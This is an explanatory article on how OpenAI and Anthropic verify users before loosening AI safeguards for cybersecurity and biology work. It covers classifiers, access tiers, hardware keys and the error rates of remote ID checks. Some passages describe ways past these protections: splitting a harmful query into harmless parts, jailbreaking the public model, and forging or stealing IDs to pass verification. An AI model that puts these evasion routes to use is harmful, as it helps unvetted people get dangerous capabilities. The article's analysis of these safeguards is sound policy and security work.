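# Identity verification for access to sensitive AI capabilities: organisations and individual researchers

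## Why AI providers restrict some capabilities by user

Identity verification for access to sensitive AI capabilities means checking who a customer is before letting them use an AI model for work that the provider blocks for everyone else, mainly in cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, both run trusted access programmes, in which a provider loosens safeguards (measures that stop a model from helping with a request) or opens a restricted model for applicants it has verified. Some programmes admit individuals, some admit only organisations, and some admit individuals only to the lowest tier. These differences may not be noticeable to a security team at a large bank, but they can determine whether a doctoral student, or someone who looks for software flaws from home, has access to the most useful models at all.

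### What the text of a request leaves out

Much of the work in both fields is dual-use, meaning it can serve legitimate purposes or cause harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". A developer types this before fixing a program, but someone who plans to break into a company can paste in that company's code and type the same words, so the word "my" isn't evidence of who owns the code. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives an example from biology: which features of viral surface proteins do human antibodies recognise? This is an ordinary question in immunology, but the answer is also a small part of what someone would want to know to make a virus harder for the immune system to detect.

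Wybitul argues that a provider can't rely on clues in the rest of the conversation, because the user supplies all of them and can make them up. An attacker can also break a plainly harmful question into mundane ones, each of which a filter will pass. So a provider that judges by text alone will turn away some legitimate users and help some malicious ones. Making the filter stricter or looser mostly reduces one error by increasing the other.

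After restoring its Claude Fable 5 model to general use in July 2026, Anthropic published the four categories into which its cyber classifiers sort requests. (A classifier is a separate automated filter that reads requests or answers and blocks or reroutes those it flags.) The categories are prohibited use, such as ransomware; high-risk dual use, such as penetration testing, in which a tester breaks into a system with its owner's permission; low-risk dual use; and benign use, such as debugging. Anthropic writes that context separates legitimate from harmful requests in the high-risk group, meaning who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Neither is visible to Fable 5, so Anthropic blocks the whole high-risk group. It also blocks a band of harmless requests that look similar, which it calls a safety margin, and it made that band wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

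OpenAI set out a similar scale for biology in its July 2025 system card for ChatGPT Agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer. The scale runs from general scientific explanation to weaponisation. The category in between, high-risk dual use, covers detailed help with designing or growing self-replicating biological agents, and so includes much vaccine research. Verification matters mostly for these middle categories, because help with extortion or bioweapons is off limits even to verified users, and ordinary tasks such as debugging don't require verification.

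Blocking requests by their text appears to affect few sessions overall, but it affects users in some fields much more than others. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) put the share of sessions that triggered Fable 5's safeguards at under 5%. At launch, however, those safeguards diverted most requests about biology and chemistry to a weaker model, so a molecular biologist would probably trigger them far more often than a lawyer. Wybitul estimates that only 0.85% of queries would meet extra friction if every question about pathogens required verification. That average also hides the effect on the small group of people who ask most of those questions.

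Wybitul argues that verification can be a pure gain for users if providers ask for it only where they would otherwise refuse. A blocked user can then accept the refusal, as before, or prove who they are. This holds only if providers don't also put previously open material behind a check, because people who cannot pass it would lose access they had. Wybitul accepts that such restrictions have drawbacks even when the system works perfectly.

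### How two accounts get different answers

The simplest method is to change the filter around the model and leave the model itself unchanged. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes an early case. Anthropic used real-time classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and exempted some users with a legitimate business need after vetting them manually.

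OpenAI's classifiers still run for verified security workers, but they are less strict. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to the same prompt at two access levels. The user asks for a working demonstration of a published software flaw to check that a fix works. GPT-5.5 writes the demonstration for an account with trusted access, but for an ordinary account it declines and offers safer help, such as a tool that looks for outdated versions.

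Providers also train models themselves to refuse some requests. These refusals can be partial. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) says the company trains its models to give the general public high-level answers on dual-use biology but leave out step-by-step detail that a novice could misuse. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so a provider cannot lift a trained refusal for one account as easily as it can lift a filter. Instead, it usually trains a second, more permissive version, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4-Cyber in April 2026 and GPT-5.5-Cyber in May. OpenAI intended the May model to be more willing than GPT-5.5, but not much more capable. In OpenAI's published comparison, when a user asked for a test of a software flaw on a live server, GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined and GPT-5.5-Cyber complied.

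Anthropic took another route with Fable 5, which it released to the general public in June 2026. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes the same handover. Anthropic reasons that a weaker answer serves the user far better than a refusal. That is often true if the user knows about the switch, but a researcher who does not know will take the weaker answer for the best one available. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that AI researchers reacted angrily when they learned that some downgrades would be invisible, and that Anthropic then agreed to alert the people affected.

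Vetted users got Claude Mythos 5 instead. It is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, and the same is true of their successors, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. The public model therefore still contains the dangerous knowledge, and a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model past its safeguards) could in principle extract it.

A provider can also build a restricted model with more specialist knowledge than its public one. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for drug discovery and other life-science research, from GPT-5.5 with additional biological data. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that it scored 63.2% on a test of practical laboratory work, against 55.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI also trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, and runs it without the automatic monitors that block unsafe answers from its flagship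 models in real time. The model still refuses requests that would help someone build a biological weapon, and OpenAI checks for misuse afterwards, but the system card names trusted access as the primary safeguard. Admitting the wrong user therefore does more damage than it would in a programme where a classifier still blocks unsafe answers.

In theory, separate models give the strongest protection, because nobody can extract knowledge that a model never learned. Wybitul thinks providers would need dozens of variants to cover many fields, and calls that impractical.

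### What a check can establish

A provider verifying a user may want to know who the applicant is, whether they are qualified, and whether they mean well. These are separate questions, and documents help much more with some than with others.

AI providers are best at checking identity. A passport and a live selfie can tie an account to a person, and a registration number can tie it to a company. Identity verification usually relies on such evidence to check that applicants are the real people or legal entities they say they are. Passing does not by itself give an applicant access to a restricted capability. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* calls verification "one part of access eligibility" and says a product may require further steps, including a separate review.

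Qualifications are harder to prove. An organisation applying for the middle tier of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, whose rules date from 6 October 2026, may submit its testers' security certificates, their public research or a redacted test report as evidence. Such documents show that someone has done competent work before, but they favour people whose employer or country issues them. Wybitul warns that a check based on certificates unavailable in parts of the world would shut out legitimate researchers. An excellent self-taught researcher may also have almost nothing to submit. Permission is easier to prove than skill in one respect, because a system's owner can confirm in writing that a given test may go ahead.

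Providers cannot establish an applicant's intent from documents alone, because a criminal can hold a valid passport and a genuine certificate. Anthropic forbids "any request with stated malicious intent" in every tier, but this rule does not catch users who hide their intent. Providers therefore ask applicants to describe the planned work, require attestations (signed statements that certain facts or controls are in place), and store prompts and answers so that they can look for misuse later. With GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI uses business checks to confirm that an applicant is authentic, reviews the proposed use separately, and then monitors whether actual use fits the approved purpose.

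Identity checks indirectly affect intent, because a named person has more to lose. Wybitul expects ordinary ID checks, which cost under $2 per user, to serve mainly as a deterrent and as a trail for investigators after an incident. They should deter curious or careless users, but will do less against someone who has stolen a verified account or whose government would shield them.

This weakness in judging intent helps explain why providers care about the institution behind an applicant. An institution can see things that a provider cannot, such as whether a project exists and whether the person asking works on it. Under organisation-level access, the provider admits a legal entity, which then chooses which of its members may use the model. Each user's place is called a seat. Individual access goes to one named person, with or without an employer's backing, and in Anthropic's words "covers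 only you". OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* form is for organisations only. The person submitting it must show authority to apply, and the research purpose must fit the institution's mission. OpenAI leaves it to the admitted organisation to appoint someone to oversee its members' use, so the employer makes some of the judgements about individuals that the provider would otherwise make.

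The word "organisation" can be misleading, though, because its meaning varies between programmes. *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* (Singh, 2025) describes a "Verified Organisation" status that a developer obtained with one person's government ID. Here "organisation" meant an account on OpenAI's API, the interface through which software connects to its models, and a lone programmer could have one. In the later biology programmes, it means an institution with a mission and someone authorised to sign on its behalf.

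### From structured access to trusted access programmes

The idea of giving only some people access to a model predates these programmes. Shevlane (2022) named and justified the approach in *Structured Access*. A developer that publishes a model's files cannot take them back or stop recipients from removing the safety features. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can give users access to certain capabilities and withdraw it later. Shevlane's early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which only approved users could access. Shevlane also compared the approach to that of laboratories that make DNA to order and screen customers' requests.

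Shevlane distinguished controls built into the software from controls built into the procedure for getting access. A developer that does not want its model used for medical diagnosis can remove medical text from the training data, or it can vet users and turn away those who want a diagnosis. Trusted access programmes combine the two by relaxing the software control for users who pass the procedure. Shevlane also noted that the developer need not decide who gets access, since governments could regulate that decision or other bodies could take it over.

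The question of who would be left out came up early as well. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) welcomed structured access as a way for academics to study industry's models, and asked how a diverse range of researchers and institutions could get it without entrenching existing inequalities. The main steps since then are these:

- April 2025: OpenAI introduced ID checks for API organisations that wanted its most advanced models, as Singh reported.
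- May 2025: Anthropic disclosed that it exempted some vetted users from its weapons classifiers.
- July 2025: OpenAI said it was building a life-science access scheme; OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* limits it to select institutions with service agreements.
- 5 February 2026: OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot.
- 7 April 2026: Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners its Mythos model for defensive security work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.
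- 14 April 2026: OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.
- April 2026: OpenAI introduced the first GPT-Rosalind, a date given in OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026).
- By April 2026: Anthropic was taking requests for a "safeguards adjustment" through a form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*.
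- 9 June 2026: Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted users, then suspended both three days later on a US government directive.
- August 2026: Anthropic reported the first participants in a life-science programme that it was setting up with the US government.
- 6 October 2026: Anthropic replaced the single level of its Cyber Verification Program with three tiers, and opened only the lowest to individuals.

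## How people and organisations are verified

To get looser cybersecurity safeguards from OpenAI or Anthropic, an individual must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. OpenAI also requires a physical security key. An organisation must supply its registration details, and an administrator of its account must apply. Anthropic asks for much more evidence from teams that test systems by attacking them, and a company can produce some of it more easily than a university laboratory can.

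### Photo ID and selfie

Anthropic and OpenAI both require the original identity document. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* allows a passport, a driving licence or a national identity card, but not a photocopy, a screenshot or a digital licence stored on a phone. OpenAI's list is similar but also includes residence permits and employment authorisation cards, which a foreign student may already have. Neither company accepts student cards or employee badges, so at this stage a doctoral student needs the same documents as anyone else.

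The applicant photographs the document and then their own face. Software checks whether the document looks genuine, whether its photo matches the selfie, and whether the selfie shows a live person instead of a printed picture or a mask. Both companies use the same vendor, Persona Identities. According to *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, in the trade publication Biometric Update, OpenAI combines these checks with know-your-customer (KYC) checks, a form of identity and risk screening that began in banking, and with signals such as the health of the applicant's device.

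OpenAI requires applicants to be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan, and it does not offer the programme in every region. Anthropic requires a paid plan or a billed API account. It asks individuals to describe their security work and accept the programme's terms, and aims to decide on applications for the lowest tier within two days. Rejected applicants can apply again after seven days.

A rejected applicant may not learn why they were rejected. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, one applicant posted a record of the data their browser had exchanged with OpenAI. OpenAI's server listed the account as eligible before the check. Persona displayed a message that the form was complete, but ChatGPT then showed that the applicant's identity "couldn't be verified or your account is ineligible". The record doesn't show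 the reason, since a person can complete the form and still fail the check. The message doesn't distinguish a failed identity check from an ineligible account, so an honest applicant cannot tell whether to take a better photo or give up. OpenAI tells applicants that its support staff can't give details of the checks behind a result.

### What a hardware key adds

OpenAI now runs Trusted Access for Cyber under the name Daybreak, and individuals can apply only for its lower tier, Daybreak Blue. In November 2026 OpenAI listed the steps in this order:

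1. The applicant signs in to a ChatGPT account and opens a setup checklist.
2. They turn on Advanced Account Security, a setting that replaces the password, and register at least two sign-in methods. One must be a physical FIDO2 key.
3. They save a set of recovery keys. OpenAI signs them out of every device, and they sign back in with one of the new methods.
4. They complete the identity check.
5. They choose which hardware key to use for Daybreak.
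6. They return to the checklist for the result.

FIDO2 is an open standard for signing in without a password. When someone registers a key, the device creates two linked codes, one public and one private, and gives the website only the public one. At each login the website sends a new challenge, the device signs it with the private code, and the website checks the signature. A fake login page therefore captures nothing that a thief can reuse. A passkey on a phone or in a password manager works the same way, but OpenAI doesn't count passkeys that can be copied between devices towards this requirement. OpenAI also checks the key's model using signed information from the key, and two models, the TrustKey T110 and T120, currently fail.

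The ID check links a person to an account once, and the key protects that account at later logins. A successful login proves that someone has the registered device, but not who that person is. A verified user could still sign in and hand the laptop to a friend. The key is much more effective against theft, because a criminal who has only the victim's password can't get in. This addresses one of the main weaknesses of ID checks, which can't stop an outsider from taking over an account after its owner has passed.

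Most professionals can afford a hardware security key. When OpenAI launched the security setting, it arranged for the manufacturer Yubico to sell a pair of keys for $68, less than half the retail price, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI now lets you lock your ChatGPT account with a hardware key*. Applicants need only one key and can buy any compatible make. OpenAI offers the discounted pair only in the US, the UK and the European Economic Area, so researchers elsewhere, for example in Nairobi or Dhaka, may pay more for the same keys.

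According to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, the setting turns off password resets and recovery by email or text message. A user who loses a key can start again with a saved recovery key after a 48-hour wait. Someone who loses every sign-in method and every recovery key may lose the account permanently, and support staff cannot restore access. In return, OpenAI doesn't train its models on conversations while the setting is on.

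OpenAI does not offer Advanced Account Security on enterprise-managed accounts or on accounts whose email domain an organisation has verified and claimed. So if a university has claimed its domain, a postdoc cannot complete the individual route from a university account. The postdoc would need a personal account, or the university would have to apply. Members of a small-business workspace must still meet the key requirement.

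OpenAI first told individual members with access to its most permissive models to turn on Advanced Account Security from 1 June 2026. It later tightened the rule to require a hardware-backed passkey and moved the deadline to 1 September, which its help pages now give as 1 October for existing users. Organisations have had an easier option from the start, because OpenAI accepts their word instead of inspecting a key as it does for individuals. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT advanced account security adds passkeys and hardware keys* quotes OpenAI as saying they can attest that their own sign-in system resists phishing.

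Anthropic does not list a particular device. From 15 December 2026, however, its lowest tier will also require multi-factor authentication that resists phishing.

### Legal name, email domain and administrator

An organisation applying to Anthropic gives its legal name, address and business registration number. The person applying must also have a photo ID ready and may have to take a selfie. Universities, nonprofits and government teams go through the same "business" route as companies.

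An owner or administrator of the organisation's account has to submit the application, and the account has to use the organisation's email domain if it has one. Other members should not apply separately. An approval covers only the account that applied, and Anthropic treats a Claude workspace and an account on Claude Console, its developer platform, as separate organisations. A university with accounts in several departments may therefore need several applications, even though it is one legal entity.

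Customers who use Claude through a cloud company must also prove that they control the cloud account. On Amazon's cloud, the applicant enters the 12-digit account number and creates a verification role in the account. On Google's, they enter a project ID and run a command that Anthropic supplies. On Microsoft's, they set up a Claude model, enter the subscription and directory IDs, and then run the commands. Anthropic's portal then checks that the change to the account has taken effect, since an outsider who knew only the account number could not make that change.

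Each item proves something fairly narrow. A registration number shows that a legal entity exists, an email address shows that the applicant has a mailbox there, and administrator rights show control of an account. A laboratory manager could have all of these without the university's leadership knowing about the application. To prevent this, OpenAI can ask for proof that the applicant is authorised to complete verification, but it does so only in some cases. It may also ask for official business documents and a tax number, check them against public registers, and screen the organisation for compliance risks. In August 2026 OpenAI let any individual start an enterprise's application to Daybreak, but required an administrator to approve and submit it.

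OpenAI may also ask about the organisation's cybersecurity capabilities and the work it wants to do. OpenAI says a commercial contract alone does not guarantee admission.

### Evidence for offensive security teams

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program asks for the most detailed evidence at its middle tier, Red Team Access, which is for organisations that find weaknesses in systems by attacking them with permission. The requirements depend on the applicant under the rules of 6 October 2026.

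A company with its own testing team must first prove that it runs a serious security programme. It can submit the cybersecurity section of its latest annual report, or show that it has paid outsiders for reporting flaws for at least 12 months. It can also submit a current certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for information security management, or a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. It then names the team and its leader, gives a rough headcount, and confirms that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. Finally, it must prove the team's skill with either certificates, public research or a redacted test report.

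A firm that tests other companies' systems needs only one piece of evidence, in its own name. This can be an accreditation such as CREST, full membership of FIRST (an international association of incident-response teams), a recent credit in the CVE system (the public catalogue of software flaws), or authority to assign CVE numbers.

Small firms without any of these have a separate route, but they must submit more evidence. The business must have been registered for at least a year and have public information about its testing services. At least two of its testers must have offensive security certificates. It must also supply a client reference, a test report or a statement of work from the past 12 months. A newer firm would have to wait, unless it had a CVE credit for one of its discoveries. Government teams do not have to prove that they have a security programme, but otherwise supply much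 the same evidence as a company's own team.

Anthropic has no separate list for academic laboratories. A laboratory would probably apply as an in-house team, with mixed results:

| Evidence | Who must supply it | Could a university laboratory? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal name, address and registration number | Every organisation | Yes, through the central administration |
| Organisation's email domain | Every organisation that has one | Yes |
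| Application by an account owner or administrator | Every organisation | Yes, if it runs its own account or persuades whoever does |
| Annual report section, ISO 27001 certificate, SOC 2 report or 12-month paid bug bounty | In-house team (any one) | Only if the university has one that covers it |
| Team's name, leader and headcount | In-house team | Yes; the principal investigator is the obvious leader |
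| Advance approval of each test | In-house team | Yes for its own test systems; otherwise it needs the owner's consent |
| Certificates, public research or a redacted report | In-house team (any one) | Yes; published papers are its best evidence |
| CVE credit, accreditation, FIRST membership or CVE numbering authority | Testing firm (any one) | Possibly a CVE credit, but this route is for firms |
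| Two certified testers plus recent client work | Small testing firm | Unlikely, unless it sells testing services |

A good university security laboratory would therefore have little trouble showing skill. It would find it harder to prove that it has a security programme, because that depends on what the university's central IT department has done. A CVE credit would be enough on its own for a commercial testing firm, but a laboratory with a dozen might still lack a document that Anthropic asks for. The laboratory would also have to attest to background checks and organisation-controlled devices, but many students work on their own laptops.

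Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public register. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The name on each document must also match the applicant's, so a university could have trouble if a certificate names its hospital or computing service instead. Providing everything on the relevant list doesn't guarantee approval.

### When one person's ID stood for an organisation

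OpenAI's "Verified Organisation" check of April 2025 required only one person's government ID. Singh reported that each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI introduced the check after saying that it would remove certain accounts belonging to users from China and North Korea, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025).

Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* suggested reasons for the design. Tying each developer to a single client would help OpenAI vet organisations, and a real name would help it trace dangerous prompts that got past its safeguards. Forrester also thought developers would probably have to prove their affiliation with the organisation.

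One user's experience suggests that this proof could be weak. In the forum thread *Organization Verification failed after identity verification*, the user describes inviting someone new to the platform and making them an account owner. The new owner then verified the organisation with a Canadian passport. The user doesn't say whether OpenAI asked for evidence that this person worked there. If it did not, the check would show that a real person was willing to present a passport for the account, but not whether the organisation legally existed, whether it had agreed to the application, or who else was using the account.

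By October 2026 OpenAI had separated business verification from identity verification, and different products require one or both. The 90-day limit no longer appears in its rules. An individual may verify only one account or organisation, and trying to verify more can lead to blocked access. A postdoc who uses their passport to verify a laboratory's API account might therefore be unable to verify a personal account later, so the laboratory may want to decide in advance whose ID to use.

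### How often remote checks go wrong

A remote check can reject a genuine applicant or accept a false one. The General Services Administration (GSA), the US agency behind the government sign-in service Login.gov, studied wrongful rejections. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) analyses the results. Between August 2023 and April 2024, 3,991 people used their own phones to photograph their ID and their face for each of five commercial products. The researchers reviewed the transactions to exclude fraudulent ones, so almost every rejection in the results was a mistake. They gave the products animal names to keep the vendors anonymous.

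| Product | Genuine users rejected | Margin (percentage points) | Groups outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | ±4.5 | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | ±7.9 | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | ±4.9 | Asian American and Pacific Islander users, rejected less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | ±5.5 | Black users and users with the darkest skin tones, rejected more often |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | ±8.2 | None |

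To find the margins, the researchers repeatedly drew random samples from the participants and measured how far group results varied by chance. They flagged any race, gender, age or skin-tone group whose rejection rate fell outside a product's range. Dingo's range ended at 21.3%, so it rejected Black users at a rate more than a third above its average. The method can miss real differences when a group is small. Only 576 participants had the darkest skin, and three of the other products came close to their upper limits for that group.

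These figures probably overstate how many honest applicants an AI provider permanently turns away. GSA did not tell participants whether they had passed, so they had no reason to retake a blurred photo. Anthropic allows several attempts and says that a better photo or a different ID resolves most failures. But the study left out people who gave up partway, who may have found the technology harder to use. The results also don't show how well Persona performs. Biometric Update's *GSA equity test shows selfie biometrics effective* lists the vendors that GSA had said it was considering, and Persona is not among them.

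The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) define three levels of identity assurance. The first requires a service to confirm that the claimed identity exists and to get some assurance that it belongs to the applicant. The second requires more evidence and stronger proof that the identity belongs to the applicant, and aims to stop basic forgeries and the use of stolen documents. The third requires a trained agent to deal directly with the applicant at a controlled site, and the service must collect a biometric such as a face image or fingerprint. A remote passport and selfie check looks most like the second level, although neither Anthropic nor OpenAI names a level on its verification page.

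NIST's limits for the technology are more specific:

- Face matching may wrongly accept at most 1 in 10,000 impostors and wrongly reject at most 1 in 100 genuine users.
- Document checks may accept at most 10% of fakes and reject at most 10% of genuine documents.
- Liveness checks must let through fewer than 7% of attempts to fool them with a false face.
- Biometric performance for any demographic group may be at most 25% worse than for the population as a whole.

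A product that only just met these limits for faces and documents would still turn away about 11% of genuine applicants on a first attempt, assuming the two errors were independent and not counting liveness failures. That is close to Marmot's result, the best in the GSA study. NIST therefore asks services to provide other ways to verify identity, such as a trained referee who can consider unusual cases, or someone who can vouch for the applicant. A supervisor could in principle vouch for a student whose documents don't match after a change of name.

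The guidelines cover only natural persons, so they contain no standard for checking an organisation. They also do not cover how to decide whether a correctly identified applicant is suitable for a service, such as access to dangerous capabilities.

GSA did not measure how often checks accept false applicants. AI providers worry more about this error than about rejecting genuine applicants, because a single attacker may be enough to cause serious harm. The US Department of Homeland Security tested for it in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, which examined each part of the check separately.

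Document checks were the weakest part of verification. The US Department of Homeland Security tested seven products on IDs from Maryland and California and on fakes from one of its own laboratories. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, five accepted more fakes than the department's threshold allowed. The product that rejected the fewest real IDs, 0.6%, accepted 13.8% of fakes. Another rejected over 97% of real IDs and still accepted more than 10% of fakes. The best product did far better, so the choice of vendor matters a great deal.

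Face matching went better. The department tested products with 1,632 volunteers and three models of phone, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten of 16 products met all its minimum standards, although three rejected more than half of genuine users. However, Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that the typical product wrongly matched people 11 times as often when their demographics were similar, and that only seven products kept this error to an acceptable level. This error matters because a thief with a choice of stolen passports would presumably pick one whose owner looked similar.

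Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* covers 18 liveness products, which varied widely in how well they stopped attacks. Only one of the 12 passive products met the minimum standard for stopping attacks, and it let through 1.7% of attacks. Three of the six active products met the standard. One of those three stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of genuine users.

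An impostor with someone else's genuine passport has to beat the face match, probably with a mask, an altered image or a strong resemblance. An attacker who puts their own photo on a forged ID will pass both the face match and the liveness check, because they are a live person and the photo is of them. Only the document check and any comparison against government records can stop them. Fatima and colleagues note that comparing against these records, where available, can improve accuracy. The department did not name the products, so these results don't show how easily a forger could get past Persona.

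### Storing faces and documents

Applicants also take a risk by handing over their ID and images of their face, because they can't replace a face after a leak as they would a password. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that some users worried about storage and reuse when Anthropic introduced the checks in 2026. The company's revised privacy policy then took effect on 8 July. According to Techzine, it allows Anthropic to store a scan of an ID, a photo or video of the user, and "facial geometry templates" (face measurements that software can use for matching). Techzine objects that the policy does not explain exactly when Anthropic may demand verification, or what happens to someone who refuses.

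Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm identity and meet its legal and safety obligations, and never to train models. Persona collects and holds the images. Anthropic's staff can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal, but do not copy them to Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic says it does not share the data for marketing, but may share it to comply with valid legal demands. It also limits how Persona may use the data, although an earlier version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* let Persona use it to improve its fraud prevention.

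This answers the worry about training better than the worry about storage, because the images still exist. As data controller, Anthropic decides how they may be used and how long Persona keeps them. Its verification page doesn't state a retention period and refers readers to the privacy policy. NIST's guidelines would require a public default retention period and deletion process, as well as the applicant's explicit consent. Persona also handles age verification for ChatGPT, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*, so a breach at Persona could affect customers of both Anthropic and OpenAI.

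Anthropic's age checks show that a more private design is possible. *Age assurance on Claude*, published by Anthropic, says that another vendor, Yoti, deletes the images as soon as it has checked someone's age and sends Anthropic only a pass or a fail. But an age check only has to establish one fact once. If Persona deleted everything immediately, Anthropic could not review a disputed result, and investigators would have less evidence after an attack. Deleting the images after a short appeal period would partly address the privacy objection while keeping a record of the verified name.

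Applying as an organisation exposes fewer people to this risk. Anthropic asks for the ID of the person who applies, and an administrator can then add colleagues without a new application. A team of 40 may need to show Anthropic only one passport, while 40 independent researchers would each have to show their own. The revised privacy policy also does not cover business customers.

### OpenAI's verification fault of August 2026

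On 19 August 2026, people whom OpenAI had already admitted to Daybreak Blue found that their access had disappeared. In the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, several wrote that the programme's page had gone back to "Start verification". One had passed the check eight days earlier, and another had lost access the day after receiving a welcome email.

OpenAI replied in the thread that a technical issue had affected "a limited set of users", who would need to verify again. It said it had emailed them instructions, but didn't say how many users were affected. Some users reported that the link wouldn't start a new check, or that OpenAI still rejected them after they completed Persona's steps. Two wrote that the system locked them out after three attempts. Forum posts come mostly from people with problems, so they don't show how many others got their access back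 without difficulty.

*Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) is a first-hand account by a user who had used the programme for more than a month. Support staff confirmed that a technical fault had removed the user's access and told them to apply again. When they did, OpenAI found them ineligible, and support said it could neither restore the earlier approval nor change the new result.

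OpenAI later gave a slightly fuller account on its help page, writing that it had corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from affected individual accounts. It added, "This was our error, and we're sorry for the disruption." This wording might mean that the faulty process had admitted people without checking them properly, in which case some of the later rejections could have been correct. OpenAI has not explained what the fault was.

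Whatever the cause, the affected users had to apply again under the current requirements, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a rejection, so a user rejected by mistake may have no recourse. Anthropic, by contrast, invites people who have used up their attempts to contact it for a review. OpenAI's notice concerned only individual accounts, and its help pages direct organisations with access problems to their account team.

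## Access tiers for cybersecurity work

Someone who passes Anthropic's or OpenAI's checks as an individual can normally get only the lowest tier of access for cybersecurity work. Both companies reserve the higher tiers for organisations. These cover breaking into systems with permission and writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. Anthropic's lowest tier gives individuals its strongest models for a limited set of tasks, while OpenAI's loosens safeguards on some older models but not on the newest ones.

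### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's public models block most cybersecurity work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Approved users face fewer blocks, depending on their tier. In early December 2026 Anthropic listed these rules:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work unblocked | Security operations, responding to attacks, malware analysis, building attack detection, assessing and confirming flaws | Authorised penetration testing, simulated attacks, writing attack tools and exploits | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
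| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Account needed | Any paid plan or the API | Enterprise plan or API | Enterprise plan or API |
| Approved users | No default limit; individual access covers one person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target decision time | Two days | Two weeks, but longer at present because of high demand | None |

An organisation that applies for a higher tier and qualifies for a lower one can use the lower one while it waits.

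All three tiers include the same models, including Claude Mythos 5.2, the strongest Anthropic offers for security work, but they differ in what the classifiers let through. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the model as open to "vetted organizations", which might discourage individuals from applying. The programme's rules are clearer, since they set usage limits for Mythos on Pro and Max, two plans for individuals. Pro subscribers must buy extra credits to use it. Max subscribers can use up to half their weekly allowance on Mythos and Fable models combined.

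It's less clear how much of a track record an individual needs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reported in October that individual researchers may qualify if they have a record of reporting vulnerabilities, and CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* gave the same condition. Anthropic's December rules don't list such a record among the things an individual has to prepare. A record probably still helps, because Anthropic advises applicants to make their bug bounty profiles public. (In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its products.) A student who has never reported a flaw can therefore apply, but will have less evidence to offer.

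Anthropic measured the difference between the tiers with Claude Opus 5.5 and a test called CyScenarioBench, in which a model has to plan and carry out a cyber operation with several stages. The model made five attempts at each of ten challenges. Help Net Security reports the results:

- Without programme access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt.
- With Defense Access, they blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded.
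- With Red Team Access, they blocked nothing, and the model completed 34 of the 50.

Those 34 successes are 68% of the attempts. The model scores 67.6% without safeguards, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), so the safeguards in Red Team Access had essentially no effect on this test's results. The low score under Defense Access is mostly what Anthropic intended, since that tier doesn't cover attacks. But four operations still got through, which is one reason to check identity even at the lowest tier. The test doesn't measure how often Defense Access interrupts work it is meant to allow, such as malware analysis. Anthropic warns that these interruptions will sometimes happen in every tier.

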